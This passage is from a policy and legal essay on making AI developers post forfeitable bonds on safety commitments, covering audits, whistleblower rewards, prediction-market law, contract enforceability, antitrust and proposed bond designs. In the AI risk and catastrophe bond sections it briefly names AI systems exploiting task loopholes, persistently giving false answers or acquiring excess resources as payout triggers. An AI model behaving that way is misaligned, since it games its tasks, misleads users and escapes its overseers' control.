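Raising the chance of discovery directly is usually cheaper. Suppose an auditor reopens a random half of all passes and spots 80 percent of the fakes it examines. If there is also a 10 percent chance that someone else exposes a fake within the year, the total chance of discovery rises to 46 percent. The penalties needed fall to about $760 million, and the cost of leaving the money for them idle for a year falls from $350 million to $76 million. Even if each audit cost $20 million, audits would add an average of only $10 million per milestone.

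The developer mustn't be able to predict or prepare for an audit of its test records, so it could deposit them with the escrow agent before a public lottery decides whether the auditor opens them. The auditor should also rerun some of the tests, because a developer that weakened a test may still have genuine records. Rare failures are harder to find in a sample, and even Anthropic's own search of its test transcripts missed a break-in.

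#### Protecting whistleblowers

Employees are often the only people who know that a pass is fake. If ten people know and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 percent. If better protection raises each person's chance to 5 percent, the total rises to 40 percent, and the penalties needed fall from about $3.7 billion to $870 million. (This assumes that each person decides independently. Colleagues who trust each other may all stay silent, or all come forward once one of them does.)

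Anthropic's staff can already report possible violations of its policy through an anonymous channel, according to GovAI. A bond would need a channel to the judge, so that a report doesn't depend on the company that would lose the money. Employees who own shares also lose money when their company forfeits a large stake, and a promise not to fire them doesn't compensate them for that loss.

The contract could therefore pay whistleblowers part of the forfeited money. A reward of 1 percent of a $760 million stake would be $7.6 million, enough to outweigh most people's fear of losing a job. But an employee who collects money when the company fails has the same incentive as one who has secretly bet on failure, and might cause the failure or stay quiet until it is too late to fix. The contract should pay only for evidence of concealment, and pay more for early reports. It should pay nothing to anyone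 who caused the failure, and nothing for reporting a missed commitment that the developer has already admitted.

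## Insider trading, conflicts of interest and contract law

An American developer could probably post a forfeitable bond on its own safety commitment legally if its lawyers drafted the terms carefully. Buying contracts on the same commitment on a regulated exchange would be much harder to defend legally, and an employee who did so could face dismissal and federal charges. This is because strangers on an exchange take the other side of the bet and lose money to whoever controls the outcome, while a bond has no one betting against it.

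### What an exchange may list

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees the American exchanges that sell event contracts to the public. An exchange can list a new contract without the agency's approval, one business day after certifying that the contract complies with the law. Exchanges listed about five new event contracts a year from 2006 to 2020 and about 1,600 in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026).

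By law, an exchange may list only contracts that are "not readily susceptible to manipulation". A contract on whether a developer will have its next model tested looks doubtful by that standard, because the developer decides the outcome. But control by one company evidently doesn't keep a contract off the market, since exchanges already list contracts on the release dates of video games and albums, which a studio or record label can change at will.

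An exchange can guard against insider trading in a contract on a developer's safety commitments by barring the developer and its staff from trading it. This protects other traders, but it also prevents the developer from betting its own money on those commitments.

Gibson Dunn's *The CFTC Advises Prediction Market Users* (2026) summarises an advisory that the CFTC's enforcement staff published on 25 February 2026 about two cases at the exchange Kalshi. Kalshi penalised a political candidate for trading a contract on the candidate's own campaign, because the candidate had direct or indirect influence over the outcome. It also penalised a video editor for trading on the content of videos that the editor's employer hadn't yet released.

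The candidate's case is the closest precedent for a developer betting on itself. Kalshi objected to the candidate's influence over the outcome, so a developer would gain little by pointing out that it had bet on keeping its promise. Its position might even be worse, because a candidate needs thousands of voters to agree, while a developer can decide on its own to wait for a test. But Kalshi was applying its own rules, and no court has held that betting on your own success is illegal in itself.

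In March the CFTC's staff warned exchanges about contracts that are unusually easy to manipulate. According to the law firm Willkie, the sports contracts they flagged include those on injuries, refereeing, and outcomes that one person or a small group controls. The agency also requested public comment on possible new rules. In Question 30 of *Prediction Markets* (2026), it asked how much it should matter that an event of any kind is "under the control of a single individual or small group", and whether such people might push a price in one market to influence another. A developer with publicly traded shares could do that by buying "yes" contracts to reassure its shareholders.

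However, prices may be more reliable if people with inside knowledge trade, and the CFTC asked in the preceding question whether the public benefits from letting them. It didn't answer either question in March.

### Trading on your own information

A company that buys back its shares while hiding good news cheats the shareholders who sell, because it owes them a duty. The law on event contracts is different. David Miller, the CFTC's enforcement director, explained it in a speech on 31 March, which the agency's chairman attached to his testimony to Congress, the *Opening Statement of U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission Chairman Michael S. Selig* (2026).

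Miller said the ban covers misappropriated information. A trader breaks it by knowingly using important nonpublic information in breach of a duty of trust to whoever supplied it. Traders may use secrets that they "rightfully own". Miller gave the example of a farm cooperative that sees problems with its harvest and wants to protect itself against the loss. On this reading, a developer that trades on its own release plans hasn't misappropriated anything, but it might be misappropriating information if it trades on draft test results that an evaluator shared in confidence.

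A speech doesn't bind a court, and future cases will probably raise harder questions about when traders may use nonpublic information, according to a commentary in the National Law Review. The developer would also have to avoid fraud and manipulation. The CFTC generally can't make traders disclose nonpublic information, except where something a trader has said would otherwise mislead people. If a developer publicly promises a test, privately decides to skip it, and buys "no" contracts, its promise is now misleading and it is profiting from the people who believed it.

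A developer that buys "yes" contracts and then does the promised work deceives nobody about the outcome. But if it bought them mainly to raise the price and look trustworthy, as in the earlier $5 million example, a prosecutor who could prove that motive might call it price manipulation.

Employees generally can't trade on confidential information they learn at work, because it usually belongs to their employer. Miller gave the expected date of a product launch as an example of information that could lead to an insider trading case. In an older case, the manager of an airline's fuel trading secretly copied the airline's trades in personal accounts and made $3.5 million. Trading on an offshore platform doesn't rule out charges either. In April 2026 the CFTC charged a US service member with trading on information about a secret military operation, although the platform wasn't registered with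 the agency.

Executives are in the same position as other employees unless the company agrees to their trades. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court reasoned that people don't deceive the source of their information if they tell the source they plan to trade on it. A board could therefore allow its chief executive to buy $1 million of "yes" contracts. The executive could still influence the outcome, so an exchange with a rule like Kalshi's could void the trade or punish the executive.

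Federal employees who test models face an additional ban on using nonpublic information from their work to trade event contracts for personal gain, and on passing it to someone else to trade on.

### What the December rule settles

The CFTC has a separate power to remove event contracts that it finds contrary to the public interest, but only if they involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, or a similar activity that the agency has named in a rule. In June 2026 it proposed new rules for these decisions in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026).

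Under the proposal, a contract involves one of these activities only if something that happens in the activity decides who gets paid. So a contract on an AI developer's promise wouldn't count as gaming just because people were betting on it. The CFTC used to argue that trading could itself count as gaming, and it barred Kalshi's contracts on control of Congress on that basis. A federal court rejected this argument in 2024. The table applies the June test to some possible milestones.

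| The contract pays if | Listed activity |
| --- | --- |
| The developer hires an outside auditor by 31 December | None |
| An evaluator gets weapons advice in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts | Probably none |
| The developer breaks its published safety framework | Possibly unlawful activity, because California requires large developers to follow their frameworks |
| The developer's model breaks into another company's computers | Possibly unlawful activity, though computer crimes usually require intent |
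| Someone uses the model in a terrorist attack | Terrorism |

The CFTC considered it highly likely that contracts on terrorism, or on specific acts that break federal law, would be contrary to the public interest. Contracts on serious harms would therefore be the hardest to list. This review would not apply to contracts on simple actions.

Under the proposal, it also counts against a contract on a listed activity if almost all the useful knowledge belongs to one person, or to people who can't legally trade. This is true of many decisions inside an AI company. But this factor wouldn't apply to the auditor contract in the first row, and the exchange would only have to meet its ordinary duties, including the one on manipulation.

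The CFTC's statutory power covers contracts on "excluded commodities", which include an event only if it is beyond the control of the parties to the contract. A developer that buys a contract on its own conduct plainly controls the event. The same contract might therefore fall inside or outside the CFTC's power depending on who bought it, which Congress can't have intended.

The CFTC approved the final rule on 4 December. It amends the regulation that the June proposal sought to amend and adds an appendix, according to Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026). The announcement gave no further details of the rule's provisions. A rule of this kind can determine which subjects put a contract at risk of removal, but it leaves the older duty on manipulation in place and doesn't settle whether a developer may trade on its own promise.

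The CFTC has separately proposed to codify its authority over contracts on sports, politics and culture, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify Prediction Market Authority*. Several states argue that sports contracts are gambling and that states can regulate them, and the dispute is still in the courts.

Another new rule may matter more to anyone checking a developer's bond. *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule* (Tupikova, 2026) explains that from 29 January 2027 exchanges must report event contracts under the system used for futures and collect data on traders' identities. This should make it harder for a developer to offset its bond secretly, at least on American exchanges.

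### Employers, exchanges and athletes

WIRED reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for using the company's confidential information on prediction markets, including Polymarket. OpenAI's own policy forbids staff to use such information for personal gain, so the company didn't need a regulator or a court to dismiss the employee.

Other employers have since introduced their own bans. Gibson Dunn notes that many codes of conduct already prohibit misusing confidential information, but suggests that companies mention prediction markets specifically. A flat ban on betting about the company is easier to enforce than a ban on using its secrets, because nobody has to prove what the employee knew. But it would also prohibit an engineer's sincere $500 bet that a safety project will finish on time, unless the company made an exception.

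Kalshi now checks where its users work so that it can flag likely insiders before they trade, according to Traders Union's *CFTC proposes rule framework for prediction markets*. It has also added risk scores for its markets and expanded its whistleblower process. An employee can still ask a friend to place the bet, so the checks will mostly stop people who don't try to get around them.

Sport has dealt with the same problem for much longer. Major League Baseball permanently bans players and managers who bet on games they take part in, even if they bet on their own team to win. Pete Rose accepted a permanent ban in 1989 over bets he made as manager of the Cincinnati Reds. He later admitted betting on the Reds but said he had never bet against them.

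A manager can cause problems even by betting on his own team to win. With money on tonight's game, he might tire out his best pitcher and lose the next three games. If he bets on most games but skips one, bookmakers learn something about that game. If he loses a lot of money, he may owe it to people who would like him to lose games on purpose. And investigators who find one bet can't easily be sure it was the only one.

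Most of the concerns about sports managers betting on their own teams also apply to AI developers. A developer that bets on one commitment may neglect the others, just as a manager who bets on tonight's game might neglect next week's. If it bets on four of its five commitments, traders will wonder whether it will keep the fifth, though the public might find that information useful. An executive in debt to traders who hold "no" contracts, which pay out if a commitment is broken, would be a serious danger.

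The comparison fails because athletes and developers have different motives. Athletes already have strong reasons to win, so a bet adds little that fans would want. A developer may stand to gain billions of dollars by breaking its promise, and the stake is meant to change its behaviour. A closer parallel to a bond in sport is the performance bonus, which clubs can pay even in leagues that ban players from betting on themselves. The bonus rewards success without creating a market in which someone could profit from failure.

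### Private bets and forfeitable bonds

A developer could avoid exchanges by betting privately with a sceptic, but federal law would allow this only with some sceptics, such as a hedge fund, and not with an ordinary blogger. The law defines a "swap" broadly enough to include most payments that depend on an event with economic consequences. Unless they trade on a public exchange, both sides of a swap must be "eligible contract participants", which for a company generally means having more than $10 million in assets.

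State gambling law may also be a problem. New York law makes bets on any "unknown or contingent event whatever" unlawful, with some exceptions. In Britain, by contrast, courts have been able to enforce gambling contracts since 2007.

A forfeitable bond looks less like a bet, but its payment depends on an event, so a lawyer could argue that it is a swap. The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission said in 2012 that they didn't think Congress meant to treat customary commercial agreements as swaps. Deposits that guarantee someone's performance have long been common, but one that guarantees an AI safety test and pays a hospital is new, so a careful developer would ask the regulators first.

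#### Why a court might refuse to enforce it

Suppose the developer simply signs a contract promising that, if it releases a model without outside testing, it will pay the hospital $100 million. If it then releases such a model and refuses to pay, the hospital could sue but may well lose.

American courts enforce contracts to compensate people for their losses, and generally won't enforce a term whose purpose is to punish. The parties can fix damages in advance, but the sum has to be reasonable given the expected or actual loss and how hard that loss would be to prove. If a developer promises a hospital that it will run a safety test and then skips it, the hospital loses nothing. A sum large enough to deter the developer is therefore almost by definition larger than the hospital's loss, and raising it to strengthen the deterrent makes it look more like a penalty.

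The hospital may also be unable to enforce the promise because it gave nothing in exchange. Some state courts enforce charitable pledges anyway, while others want evidence that the charity gave something in return or relied on the pledge, for example by starting to build a new ward.

An escrowed deposit helps with both problems. The hospital no longer has to sue, because the escrow agent already has the money and instructions for paying it out. The developer would have to go to court to get it back. It might still argue that the forfeiture is a penalty, and judges look at how an arrangement works rather than what the parties call it. But it would have to make that argument in public, after it had already benefited from people believing its commitment.

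The terms can reduce the risk further. The developer could put the money in a trust for the hospital and keep a right to reclaim it by showing that the test took place, rather than promise to have the model tested and agree to pay for a breach. If it then skipped the test, it would not breach a contract but would fail to meet the condition for getting its money back, as if it had made a conditional gift.

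The developer could instead choose a recipient that would be harmed if it broke the commitment. A bank that uses the developer's model for fraud checks might suffer large losses if the developer skipped a security test, but it couldn't easily prove how large. A payment to the bank could count as a fair estimate of its loss. But the payment might be far below the $3.7 billion required in the earlier example, and the bank could agree to waive it in exchange for a discount.

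The choice of law also affects how much of a stake a court would enforce. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court upheld an £85 charge for overstaying in a car park, even though the company that ran the car park had suffered no direct loss. The judges asked whether the charge was out of all proportion to a legitimate interest in having drivers follow the rules. A safety organisation might find it easier than a hospital to show a legitimate interest in a model being tested. French judges can reduce a clearly excessive penalty, so they might enforce a smaller stake than the developer announced.

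Tax and bankruptcy law could each shrink the stake after everyone has signed. If the developer could deduct the forfeited money from its taxable income, losing a $100 million stake would cost a company paying the 21 percent federal rate only $79 million. And if the developer was already insolvent when it made the deposit and went bankrupt within two years, its creditors might be able to recover the money.

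### Directors, executives and shareholders

Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts rarely second-guess a business decision that directors make in good faith, on good information and without a personal interest. A court would probably defer to a board that posted a $100 million bond to win over cautious customers. Minutes would help show that the board had considered the cost of the idle money, the chance of losing it and the expected gain.

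Anthropic and OpenAI both operate as public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This makes it easier for them than for most companies to justify a stake that costs more than it earns, though directors still can't ignore shareholders.

A bond also fits directors' duties better than an absolute promise. Delaware courts distrust contracts that stop directors from using their judgment later, and a bond leaves the board free to break the promise and pay. A stake big enough to bankrupt the company would take away that choice in practice, and a court might view it less favorably.

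Executives who stake their own money create a conflict of interest whichever way they bet. An executive who bets on failure may have to hand over the profits, because Delaware law lets a company demand what an insider made by trading on its confidential information, even if the trades did the company no harm. An executive who stands to lose $5 million if a test is late has better incentives, but may still push the company to accept a rushed test or delay a product it should release. Independent directors should approve the stake beforehand, and the executive should not help decide whether the company has met the commitment.

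If the company's shares trade publicly, it may also have to tell investors. The legal test is whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important. A $100 million deposit might not matter to Google's shareholders, but a $3.7 billion one probably would.

Under accounting rules, a developer that privately expects to miss its milestone might have to warn investors months before the judge rules, so the stake could reveal more than the developer intended. A company generally has to disclose a significant loss that is reasonably possible, and record it once it is probable and the company can estimate it. The size of a forfeiture is known in advance, so the developer could already estimate the loss.

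Staking money also makes it riskier to exaggerate. Shareholders who sue over a phrase like "we take safety seriously" often lose, because courts treat it as too vague for an investor to rely on. They would have a better case if a developer said an evaluator had six weeks' access when it had two. American law gives listed companies some protection for honest forecasts, but not for those in an initial public offering, so a developer about to sell shares for the first time has a particular reason to keep its promises vague.

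### Fines for breaking a published framework

States can penalise a developer without any of this drafting, because a legislature doesn't need the developer's consent and a statutory fine doesn't have to match anybody's loss.

Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation if a large developer breaks its published framework or makes materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, takes effect in January 2027 and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

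These fines are tiny compared with the $3.7 billion needed to deter the careless developer in the earlier example, which is equivalent to 3,700 violations at $1 million each. The investigations that come with the fines may have more effect than the fines themselves, because an attorney general can demand documents that a journalist or an evaluator has no right to see.

The European Union can impose much larger fines. Its AI Act allows fines on developers of general-purpose models of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million. However, the fines are for breaching duties under the Act, so they don't apply to breaking a promise that goes beyond those duties.

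California's approach has a similar gap, because a developer can keep its boldest promises in a separate document, as Anthropic did. A developer can attach a bond to even its boldest promise, but nobody can make it do so.

### When rivals stake money together

The earlier conditional bond, which binds each developer only if its rivals also sign, is the version most likely to lead to an antitrust case against developers.

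On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so the companies could hold safety talks. Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

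Plaintiffs in such cases have to prove that there was an agreement, and similar public statements by several chief executives aren't enough by themselves. Bonds that take effect only when every rival has signed would be proof of one. The outcome would then depend on what the developers had agreed to do.

An agreement to hold back new models for six months restricts what customers can buy, which is close to what antitrust law exists to prevent. Good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and refused to consider the argument that competition on price would lead to unsafe buildings. Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

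Agreements on testing carry less antitrust risk, because industries often set common safety standards and courts usually weigh the benefits of these against any harm to competition. Rivals could each promise to give an evaluator six weeks with a new model, while deciding for themselves when to launch it and what to charge. They should send their confidential plans to the evaluator and not to each other. Any forfeited money should go to a third party, because paying it to rivals would give them a reason to make false accusations against each other.

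That still leaves some risk, since even a shared testing period delays products. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption for AI companies but welcomed guidance from regulators. Developers can already ask the Justice Department how it would view a planned agreement. A favourable answer wouldn't stop customers from suing, but the developer's board would know that the government was unlikely to sue too.

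## Designs proposed for AI developers

Researchers and campaigners have proposed several ways to tie money to how AI developers behave. In most of them, the developer isn't really betting on its own promises, because investors or insurers bear the loss, or because the developer has to pay no matter how well it behaves. The table compares these designs with three direct stakes, in which developers or their executives would lose their own money.

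| Design | Who puts up the money | What triggers a loss | Who bears it | Who gets the money | What the developer has reason to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI risk bond | Investors | Bad AI behaviour, as the developer defined it | Investors | Victims | Look safe when it sells the bond |
| AI catastrophe bond | Investors | A court award, a measurable event or industry-wide losses | Investors | People with claims against the developer | Keep a good safety rating |
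| Fine and bounty | Insurers | Proof of forbidden AI work | Insurers, or an uninsured offender | Whoever exposed the work | Avoid forbidden work |
| Windfall Clause | Nobody in advance | Extreme profits | The developer that earns them | Good causes | Race less hard |
| Cash bond | The developer | A broken promise | The developer | A charity or safety fund | Keep the promise |
| Executive shares held back | Executives | A missed milestone | Executives | A charity or safety fund | Meet the milestone |
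| Shared pool | Several developers | One developer's broken promise | Mainly that developer | A safety fund | Keep the promise and watch rivals |

### AI risk bonds

The AI risk bond, a design from 2026, adapts the catastrophe bond to the misbehaviour of today's AI systems. Investors buy the bond, and their money is held in escrow, where the developer can't spend it. If the AI system misbehaves in a way the bond's terms describe, the money compensates the victims. Otherwise investors get it back when the bond ends, with a return that the developer pays for.

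The developer would write the trigger before the sale. It might choose a system persistently giving false answers where accuracy matters, or exploiting a loophole in its task. The proposers argue that nobody outside the company could list every possible failure, and that any fixed list would soon be out of date. Accredited auditors would rate how well the developer manages its risks, and investors would use the ratings to decide what return to demand. To keep the auditors honest, a neutral body would assign them in rotation and bar them from selling the developer other services.

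#### What investors would charge

The proposers' pricing model compares a dollar invested in the bond with a dollar invested in a safe asset. The safe asset returns *r*, including the original dollar. The bond returns *R*, or zero if the trigger occurs, which has probability *P*. The model assumes that an investor who ends up with *w* dollars gets a utility, or satisfaction, of 1 − e^(−*aw*). Each extra dollar then adds less utility than the one before, and a larger *a* means a stronger dislike of risk.

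The safe asset gives a utility of 1 − e^(−*ar*). The bond gives 1 − e^(−*aR*) with probability 1 − *P*, and otherwise gives zero. If the bond were the better deal, investors would move into it and drive its return down until the two were equal:

(1 − *P*)(1 − e^(−*aR*)) = 1 − e^(−*ar*).

Suppose *a* is 1 and the safe asset pays 4 percent, so that *r* is 1.04. The right-hand side is then 0.6465. If the trigger has a 2 percent chance, dividing by 0.98 gives 0.6597, and solving for *R* gives 1.078, so the developer has to offer a return of 7.8 percent. If the chance is 5 percent, *R* is 1.141 and the developer has to offer 14.1 percent. Investors who cared only about the average return would have accepted 6.1 and 9.5 percent. If the chance is above about 35 percent, no return is high enough to sell the bond.

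Developers can also lower the return by telling investors more. Investors who are more certain how a system will behave usually think a very bad outcome less likely, even if their average expectation stays the same. In the model's distribution of outcomes, with the trigger four units below the average, reducing the spread from 1.36 to 1 cuts *P* from 5 percent to 1.8 percent. This rewards developers only for disclosing reassuring facts, since a developer that published an alarming discovery about its system would raise its own costs.

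#### Whether a higher return disciplines the developer

A developer that lowers the chance of the trigger from 5 to 2 percent before selling a $500 million bond saves about $32 million a year. That adds up to less than $160 million over five years, compared with the $2 billion that the careless developer in the earlier example stood to gain by skipping one test.

After the sale, the bond gives the developer much less reason to be careful. Suppose the developer sells the bond at a price based on a 2 percent chance of forfeiture, then drops a safeguard, which raises the chance to 5 percent. The investors' expected loss goes up by $15 million, while the developer pays the same return and keeps whatever it saved by dropping the safeguard. The investors would lose the principal in a forfeiture, although the proposers count that loss as a further incentive for the developer to prevent accidents.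 The developer would suffer mainly through its reputation and the price of its next bond.

Letting developers write their own triggers causes another problem. The proposers expect investors to demand a higher return if a trigger is too narrow, but their own pricing condition implies the opposite, because a narrow trigger makes *P* smaller and the investors' money safer. A developer whose bond paid out only after 1,000 deaths might pay little more than the safe rate, and the low return would look like the market's judgment that its system was safe. Investors have no reason to object to such terms, and the potential victims, who do, have no part in negotiating them. The returns can serve as a measure of safety only if every developer's bond has the same trigger.

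Trout (2025) proposes a more general test in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Transferring a risk reduces harm only if whoever takes it on does enough to restore the original holder's lost incentive to take care. Insurers can do this with inspections and deductibles, but scattered bondholders can do little after buying their bonds. The bond's terms could give the developer a real, though small, stake by requiring it to supply, say, the first $100 million of a $500 million bond, to be paid out before anyone else's money.

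### AI catastrophe bonds

The proposal in AI Frontiers covers rarer and larger harms, such as an AI-run cyberattack that severely damages a power grid. A separate legal entity, called a special purpose vehicle, would hold the investors' money in safe assets. Each year the developer would pay the investors a coupon, much like an insurance premium. If a catastrophe occurred, the investors would lose some or all of their money, which would go towards the claims.

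Unlike the return on an AI risk bond, this coupon would change during the bond's term. It would be a base rate plus a surcharge tied to a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent rating of each developer's safety practices. A developer that dropped a safeguard after the sale would then pay more, if the index's compilers noticed.

AI Frontiers assumes that investors would expect to lose 2 percent of their money a year and would want another 8 to 12 percent, four to six times the expected loss, because the risk is new and hard to estimate. The developer would therefore pay 10 to 14 percent of the sum covered each year. At those rates, five developers paying $10 million a year each would support $350 million to $500 million of cover. The formula for AI risk bonds gives an extra return of only 3.8 points for the same 2 percent chance of loss, and *a* has to be roughly 2.5 to raise that to about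 12 points.

These sums are too small to change much. If a poor rating added four percentage points to a developer's coupon, it would cost $3.2 million a year on $80 million, which is roughly one developer's share of the cover. According to AI Frontiers, the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years. Even at $1 billion for each developer, the poor rating would cost $40 million a year.

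#### Finding a trigger

Investors and victims also need to know when the bond pays. A court award is an accurate trigger, but victims might wait years for it. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, allows a quick payment but may not coincide with a catastrophe. Using total losses across the industry as the trigger avoids arguments over whose model was to blame, but a careless developer could then trigger its careful rivals' bonds too. AI Frontiers suggests combining triggers, for example by moving money into escrow when a technical failure is detected and releasing it after a court finds the developer liable.

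*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) argues that such bonds do not exist because there is no accepted measurable trigger. The paper addresses a narrower danger, in which one widely used model fails and many businesses make claims at once. An outage or the withdrawal of a model is easy to observe, but may have little to do with how much those businesses lose. The paper expects bonds to be the fifth of six possible arrangements for this danger to arrive, ahead of only a government guarantee.

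AI Frontiers also argues that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, this would be a warning that the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors could also stay away because they didn't understand the trigger. A serious AI accident would probably bring down technology shares too, so bondholders would lose money when their other investments were falling. Some could hedge by betting against those shares, but an investor who bet enough would make a net profit from a catastrophe.

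Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, doubt that bond prices would reveal much, because AI companies know far more about their systems than investors do. Somebody would still have to pay for an expensive assessment before the sale. They add that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance cover, partly because investors must put up the full sum in advance. Cristian Trout works for a company that sells insurance for AI agents and so has an interest in recommending insurers' methods. Still, the Catastrophic Risk Index would require the same assessment that Trout and colleagues call for.

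### Fines and bounties

The website Extinction Bounties proposes to make dangerous AI work illegal and pay people to expose it. Under the scheme, described on its page *The Goal*, a developer that trained a forbidden model would owe an enormous fine, and the first person to prove the violation would collect a bounty from the money. *Fine insured bounties as AI deterrent* explains that the idea comes from the economist Robin Hanson, who proposed it for crime in general.

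Few start-ups can keep tens of millions of dollars idle in case of a fine, so Extinction Bounties expects them to buy insurance. Insurers would then inspect them, refuse to cover the riskiest work and raise premiums at any sign of trouble. A legislature would have to pass the scheme into law, and a developer would owe the fine even if it had never promised anything.

Bribery is the obvious weakness. In an example from Extinction Bounties' *The Catches*, a lab faces a $50 million fine, of which the person who caught it would get $10 million. The lab offers that person $15 million to stay silent, which leaves both better off. Bribery gets harder as more people know about the violation. If five employees could each collect the $10 million, silencing them all would cost the lab at least as much as the fine.

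A larger bounty would also make silence more expensive, but it would give labs more reason to collect the bounty themselves. *Fine insured bounties as AI deterrent* points out that offenders who could turn themselves in would be paying the fine to themselves. A lab could do nearly the same by having a friend report it and hand back the bounty. With a $50 million fine and a $10 million bounty, the lab would still lose $40 million, but if the bounty were the whole fine, it would lose nothing.

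Extinction Bounties would set fines to match the harm that a developer risks causing, and these fines could be vast. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster that size has an expected cost of $16 billion, and an insurer may not want to cover a fine that large at any price a developer could pay.

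The scheme is also vague about what it forbids. Extinction Bounties says the details "can, and probably should, be left a little fuzzy", though training a model more powerful than today's would probably count. It also says that large fines and poorly defined violations could scare researchers away from useful work, including safety work. These two positions are incompatible for a fine of this size. An insurer would also need to know what was forbidden before it could set a premium.

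Hanson has also suggested, in *Foom Liability*, that courts multiply the damages for an AI accident for each of several warning signs that contributed to the harm, such as an AI system stealing property. With a multiplier of 3 and two such signs, a $10 million loss would cost the developer $90 million. A reply on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Foom liability*, proposes requiring the most ambitious labs to carry insurance against roughly $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Either rule would give developers a reason to prevent accidents, but developers would learn the cost of breaking a commitment only after someone was hurt.

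### The Windfall Clause

The Windfall Clause is a pledge to give part of any extreme profits to good causes. It applies equally to careful and careless winners, but Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) argue in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that it could still make developers safer, because a developer that would have to give away most of the prize has less reason to cut corners to win the race.

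In the model, each firm has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The safety level is the firm's chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, but safety also slows the firm down by the same amount. The firm with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. Each firm values its own victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. In the main example, two firms have capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2, and each values a rival's victory at 0.5. Without a pledge, the formulas give a 23 percent chance of disaster and an average payoff of 0.58 for each firm.

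If both firms pledge the entire windfall, neither gains anything by beating the other, so both choose full safety and the chance of disaster drops to zero. Each firm's payoff is then the value it places on the donations. A firm should therefore join if it values them at 0.58 or more, which is slightly more than it values a rival's victory.

Firms become more willing to join as the race gets more dangerous. With five firms instead of two and no pledge, the chance of disaster is 45 percent and the average payoff is 0.33. A firm should then join even if it values the donations at 0.35, which means it would rather see a rival win. Bova and colleagues suggest that the pledge take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm gives up its prize while others keep theirs.

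Bova and colleagues also argue that firms would have little reason to back out later, when they know who is ahead. Their equations support this only in part. Suppose the two firms value the donations at 0.6 and sign the pledge. In about 72 percent of races, one firm later gets more than 0.3 ahead and would do better without the pledge. These are the safer races, because a firm with that large a lead would choose a safety level of at least 0.6 anyway. In the closest races, where the danger is greatest, the leader would rather keep the pledge. Still, someone would often have to make an unwilling winner pay, and Bova and colleagues concede that a company with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings.

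Another assumption of the model is that a winner can give away everything that makes winning attractive. A developer could donate its profits but would keep its engineers, its influence over governments and its lead in the next race.

### Direct stakes

#### A cash bond

The closest published design to a forfeitable cash bond is for companies that deploy AI agents (systems that act with little supervision). In *Resourced Authority* (2026), such a company posts a bond and loses money from it if an authorised agent causes verified harm. In return, the company's liability can't exceed the bond as long as the agent stays within agreed limits. A larger bond signals that the company expects to do little harm.

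This cap would give companies a reason to volunteer, whereas a developer's only reason to post an ordinary forfeitable bond is its reputation. But offering developers a cap is dangerous. With a $1 billion cap, a $10 billion accident would cost the developer no more than a $1 billion one, and the victims would bear the rest of the loss. Unlike in the March example, the company would lose its money for causing harm, whether or not it broke a promise.

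Construction firms have posted a similar form of security, the performance bond, for much longer. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) describes how an insurer or surety company uses these bonds to provide security against a contractor's delays, defects or failure to finish, and proposes a mix of escrow, collateral and underwriting for AI agents. Unlike the hospital in the March example, a building's owner suffers a loss when the contractor fails and will try to recover the money.

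Developers could stake computing power instead of cash. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that AI agents deposit computing time, which they would forfeit for violating a contract, but it leaves the details to later work. For a developer that can't get enough chips, losing computing time might hurt more than losing cash of equal market value.

None of these designs sends a developer's money to charity, so that version is an illustration. The recipient affects how much the developer loses. If the money goes to a safety research fund, and the developer gets 30 cents of benefit from every dollar the fund spends because it can use the results, forfeiting $1 billion costs it only $700 million. A hospital would be a better recipient in that respect, because the developer would benefit less from its spending.

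#### Executive shares held back

For example, a chief executive who owns $500 million of the company's shares could put $50 million of them in escrow. A judge would later decide whether the company met its milestone. If it didn't, a charity would get the escrowed shares.

If outsiders would catch a skipped test half the time, the executive expects to lose $25 million by skipping it, or 5 percent of the total holding. Skipping the test is worth the risk only if an early release would raise the share price by more than about 5 percent. In the earlier example of a $500 billion company, a 5 percent gain came to $25 billion, and the company needed to stake almost $50 billion to offset it. The executive can stake much less because the executive receives only a thousandth of the gain.

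But the other shareholders receive the rest and would happily pay the executive $50 million to go ahead, so the agreement should forbid the company to make up the loss. This would be hard to enforce, because a grateful board could award the executive more shares two years later. The executive must also promise not to borrow against the shares in escrow or buy contracts that pay out if the milestone is missed. Everyone who can order a release should have a stake, because otherwise someone with nothing at risk may make the decision.

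#### A pool that several developers pay into

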